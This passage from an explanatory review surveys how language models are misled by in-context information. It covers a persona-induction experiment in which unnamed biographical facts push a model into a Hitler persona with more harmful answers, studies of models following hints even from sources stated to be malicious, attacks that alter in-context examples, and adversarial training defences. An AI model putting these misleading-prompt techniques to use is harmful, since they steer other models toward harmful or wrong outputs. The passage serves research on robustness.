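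Individually harmless examples can have a similar effect. In a 2026 experiment, researchers put true biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and musical tastes, into a prompt without naming him. As they added facts, the share of questions Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve, with the switch at around six facts. The model's answers to unrelated questions also became more harmful. On a varied set of 38 questions, their average safety score fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as often, but its other answers changed less.

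Several facts can together identify a persona even if none of them is suspicious alone. If each fact is true of one person in 20, and the facts are independent, six of them together fit only one person in 64 million. In a Bayesian calculation, each fact multiplies the odds in favour of the persona by 20, which raises the log odds by about 3. The cap of 4 on each example's loss, which protected the right task from a wrong label in an earlier example, would not affect any of these facts. A filter for false statements would not remove them either.

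The facts must point to a persona the model already knows well. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds produced essentially no change of persona. The researchers found that models often recognised the facts as a request to play a character, so much of the effect is probably role-play rather than a change in what the model takes itself to be, though the harmful answers are a problem either way.

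### How much models trust a source

Weighting claims by their source can make a model harder to mislead. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues tested whether small language models do this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026). They gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options and added a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain option was right. They sampled hundreds of answers to each question, with and without the hint.

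In a further test, the prompt stated how often the source of the hint was correct. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested option by

3r / (1 − r).

At 25% accuracy, which is chance level, this factor is 1, so the hint should have no effect. Below 25%, the hint should make the suggested option less likely. The table compares this factor with the models' typical responses, calculated from their average change in log odds.

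| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 27.1 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54.0 | 6.8 |

Both models moved towards the suggested option at every stated accuracy, including 0%. When the source was at chance level, Qwen responded as a Bayesian would to a source that is right 83% of the time, and Gemma as a Bayesian would to one that is right 62% of the time. Gemma's response hardly depended on the stated accuracy.

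The updates still looked Bayesian in other ways. For options that a model initially gave a probability of 10% to 90%, the average change in log odds was roughly constant. The hint also left the relative probabilities of the other three options almost unchanged. Bayes' rule predicts both results for a source that chooses its errors at random. One could therefore describe these models as doing Bayesian inference with a wrong likelihood for the source, in which even a dog's opinion counts as much as that of an adviser who is right more than 70% of the time.

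But the models may simply have learned to do what a prompt suggests. When Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial questions and rewarded it equally for following an informative and an uninformative source, it learned to follow both. Qwen and Gemma still raised the odds of the suggested option by a factor of about 1.6 when the prompt attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model. Some of the written reasoning treated the hint as an instruction. An explicit warning not to trust a quoted passage also reduced the effect of its hint but did not remove it. Both models did become less likely to choose an option when the professor said it was wrong, although a source with 0% accuracy gives the same information when it recommends that option.

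These two models are far smaller than the ones most people use. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found a related weakness in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model numerical questions, told it that a named news website gave a certain answer, and asked again. The size of the change in the model's answer correlated at only 0.03 with the website's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. These correlations pool questions with very different units, which might hide a real effect. But when the researchers compared websites on the same question, the more reliable one produced the larger change only 51% to 52% of the time. Larger and newer models were no better at favoring reliable websites.

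Part of the problem is that models don't use what they know about sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each website before updating their answers, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with an established measure of reliability. The changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. Asking for a rating first therefore helps, but even then much of the change is unrelated to how reliable the model thinks the source is.

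Small differences in wording also affect how much a model relies on a claim. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) presented the same information either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 model configurations, the "someone said" wording moved the model's probabilities 2 to 9 percentage points less in the expected direction. It is reasonable for a secondhand report to have less effect, though the data don't show how much less it should have.

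Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, examined how models combine a suggested answer with their own. Under Bayes' rule, a model's initial log odds between two answers carry over in full, and the suggestion adds to them. In arithmetic problems, the models carried over only 20% to 65% of their initial log odds. If a model initially favours the right answer by 100 to 1 but carries over 40% of its log odds, it behaves as if it favoured that answer by only 6 to 1, so even a weak suggestion can change its answer.

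Models also used suggestions that they could recognise as wrong. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. Eleven models rejected at least 90% of these solutions when they were asked only to check them and could show their working. But all twelve adopted them at least 93% of the time when asked to solve the puzzle. On scientific problems, Gemma 4 31B adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it answered at once, but 21% in the third of cases where its working was longest.

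Kawada and Kellis also tested whether models give a second message that agrees with the first as much weight. When a tool's message appeared twice word for word, the models largely discounted the repeat, as a Bayesian who attributed both copies to one source would. They gave more weight to a second message from a different channel, such as a user's statement after a tool's output, although it added less than the first. The models therefore make some allowance for repetition, but it isn't clear whether they would recognise a shared source behind messages that look different. Jhang, Schuster and colleagues found in 2026 that plain repetition can still sway models, which usually prefer institutions to individuals and social media as sources but reverse this preference when a less credible source repeats its claim several times.

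### Training against an adversary

Researchers can also train a network on examples chosen to mislead it. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues did this in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), using the regression problems of Garg and colleagues with 40 examples in each prompt. An adversary altered some of the examples to make the network give a particular wrong answer to an unaltered query.

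Altering one example can provably make a transformer with a single layer of linear attention give any answer, because its prediction is linear in the examples' outputs, as in ridge regression. Transformers similar to GPT-2 were also vulnerable. Changing the input of one example was often enough to control their answer, while changing only outputs usually required altering several examples.

In adversarial training, a program repeatedly searched for alterations that would mislead the current network, and the network then trained to answer correctly despite them. This resembles training the neural estimators on contaminated simulations, except that the program looks for the most damaging errors it can find instead of drawing them at random. Networks trained with three altered examples became much more resistant to attacks that altered seven, especially when the alterations affected the inputs.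 Adding this training to a finished network worked about as well as using it from the start.

Training protected best against the kind of alteration it used. Training on altered outputs gave only modest protection against altered inputs, and vice versa. Training on altered outputs also moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training on altered inputs reduced it only slightly. Longer prompts helped against a fixed number of altered examples but not against a fixed share. An adversary who searches harder or differently might still succeed, because the tests show only that one search method failed.

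Anwar and colleagues also found that alterations designed for one large network often failed to control another with the same architecture and training data but a different random seed. An implicit likelihood learned from the training data would not explain why the networks responded differently.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) studies a different threat, in which the examples are clean but an adversary slightly alters the query. Its theoretical analysis covers classification with two labels, 1 and −1, and normally distributed features. Without an adversary, the best classifier weights each independent feature by its mean divided by its variance. When an adversary can alter the query, the best classifier first adds a constant τ to every variance, so features with a weak signal count for less.

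Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 when the label is 1, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04. When the label is −1, the means change sign. On clean queries the two features are equally informative, and their weights are 0.5 and 5. But a small shift in the second feature can easily change the answer. Against an adversary who can move the query by a distance of 0.44, the best τ is 1 and the weights become 0.40 and 0.19. The error rates in this example are as follows.

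| Classifier | Clean queries | Altered queries |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean queries | 8% | 56% |
| Best for altered queries | 15% | 21% |

Kumano proved that adversarial training on many such tasks can teach a linear transformer with enough layers to find the best robust classifier for a new task from clean examples. Its error under attack approaches the lowest possible as the numbers of training tasks and prompt examples both grow. Ordinary training can't achieve this even with unlimited data, except in simple cases where the best robust classifier and the best classifier for clean data give features the same relative weights. The proof assumes that all tasks share the same means and variances and differ only in how the features are rotated.

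The trade-off in the table also appeared in tests with real images and standard attention. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered queries from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered it on clean ones from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% on altered queries and fell from 77.4% to 67.0% on clean ones. Kumano also proved that robust prediction can require more examples than ordinary prediction. To get within a fixed gap of the best possible error, one example is enough for ordinary prediction, but the number needed for robust prediction grows with the square root of the number of features. The examples in the prompt are always clean, so the result offers no protection against a misleading prompt.

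### True corrections and unusual tasks

A model that discounts surprising information may also ignore a true correction. None of these studies tested whether training against misleading examples makes models do this. In 20.1% of all trials in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, the model started with a wrong answer and kept it. Only some of these trials were missed corrections, because most of the claims in the experiment were false.

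Whether it pays to listen depends on how good the model's own answers are. Kawada and Kellis derive a threshold for the reliability of a source, above which consulting it improves accuracy:

(G − W) / (C − W).

G is the model's accuracy on its own, C its accuracy after a correct suggestion, and W its accuracy after a wrong one. Suppose a weak model has G = 40%, C = 95% and W = 20%. Its threshold is 27%, meaning that suggestions raise its accuracy if their source is right more often than that, so a source that is right 70% of the time helps it a great deal. A strong model with G = 90%, C = 98% and W = 40% has a threshold of 86%, so the same source lowers its accuracy. But a source that is right 95% of the time would raise the strong model's accuracy to 95%, and the model would miss that gain if it ignored all suggestions.

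Allowing for shared sources can make a model more open to corrections. Suppose nine passages give an old figure and one gives a new one, and the two figures seem equally likely beforehand. As before, each source is honest with probability 0.9 and otherwise supports its own figure whether or not it is true. If all ten passages have separate sources, the odds favour the old figure by 100 million to 1. If the nine passages copied one source, the odds are even. A learner that judged each passage by its distance from the majority would reject the correction in both cases.

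The same allowance for misleading examples would be a mistake when the examples show what a user wants. One person usually writes all the examples in a prompt, so if a model limited their combined effect on the odds to a factor of 10, no number of examples could teach it a task that it initially considered a thousand times less likely than the usual one. A user may be wrong or dishonest about a fact, but there is much less reason to doubt that their examples show what they want the model to do.

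Bigelow and colleagues' formula also fits a legitimate task in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" exchange meanings. This makes it hard to block one kind of learning without affecting the other. If training halved γ for every example, the switch in the earlier illustration would come after 144 examples instead of 36. Bringing out a harmful persona would take four times as many examples, but so would teaching harmless new labels with the same prior odds. Researchers who train a model to resist misleading prompts could measure both example counts before and after training to see how much of the added resistance also affects legitimate users.
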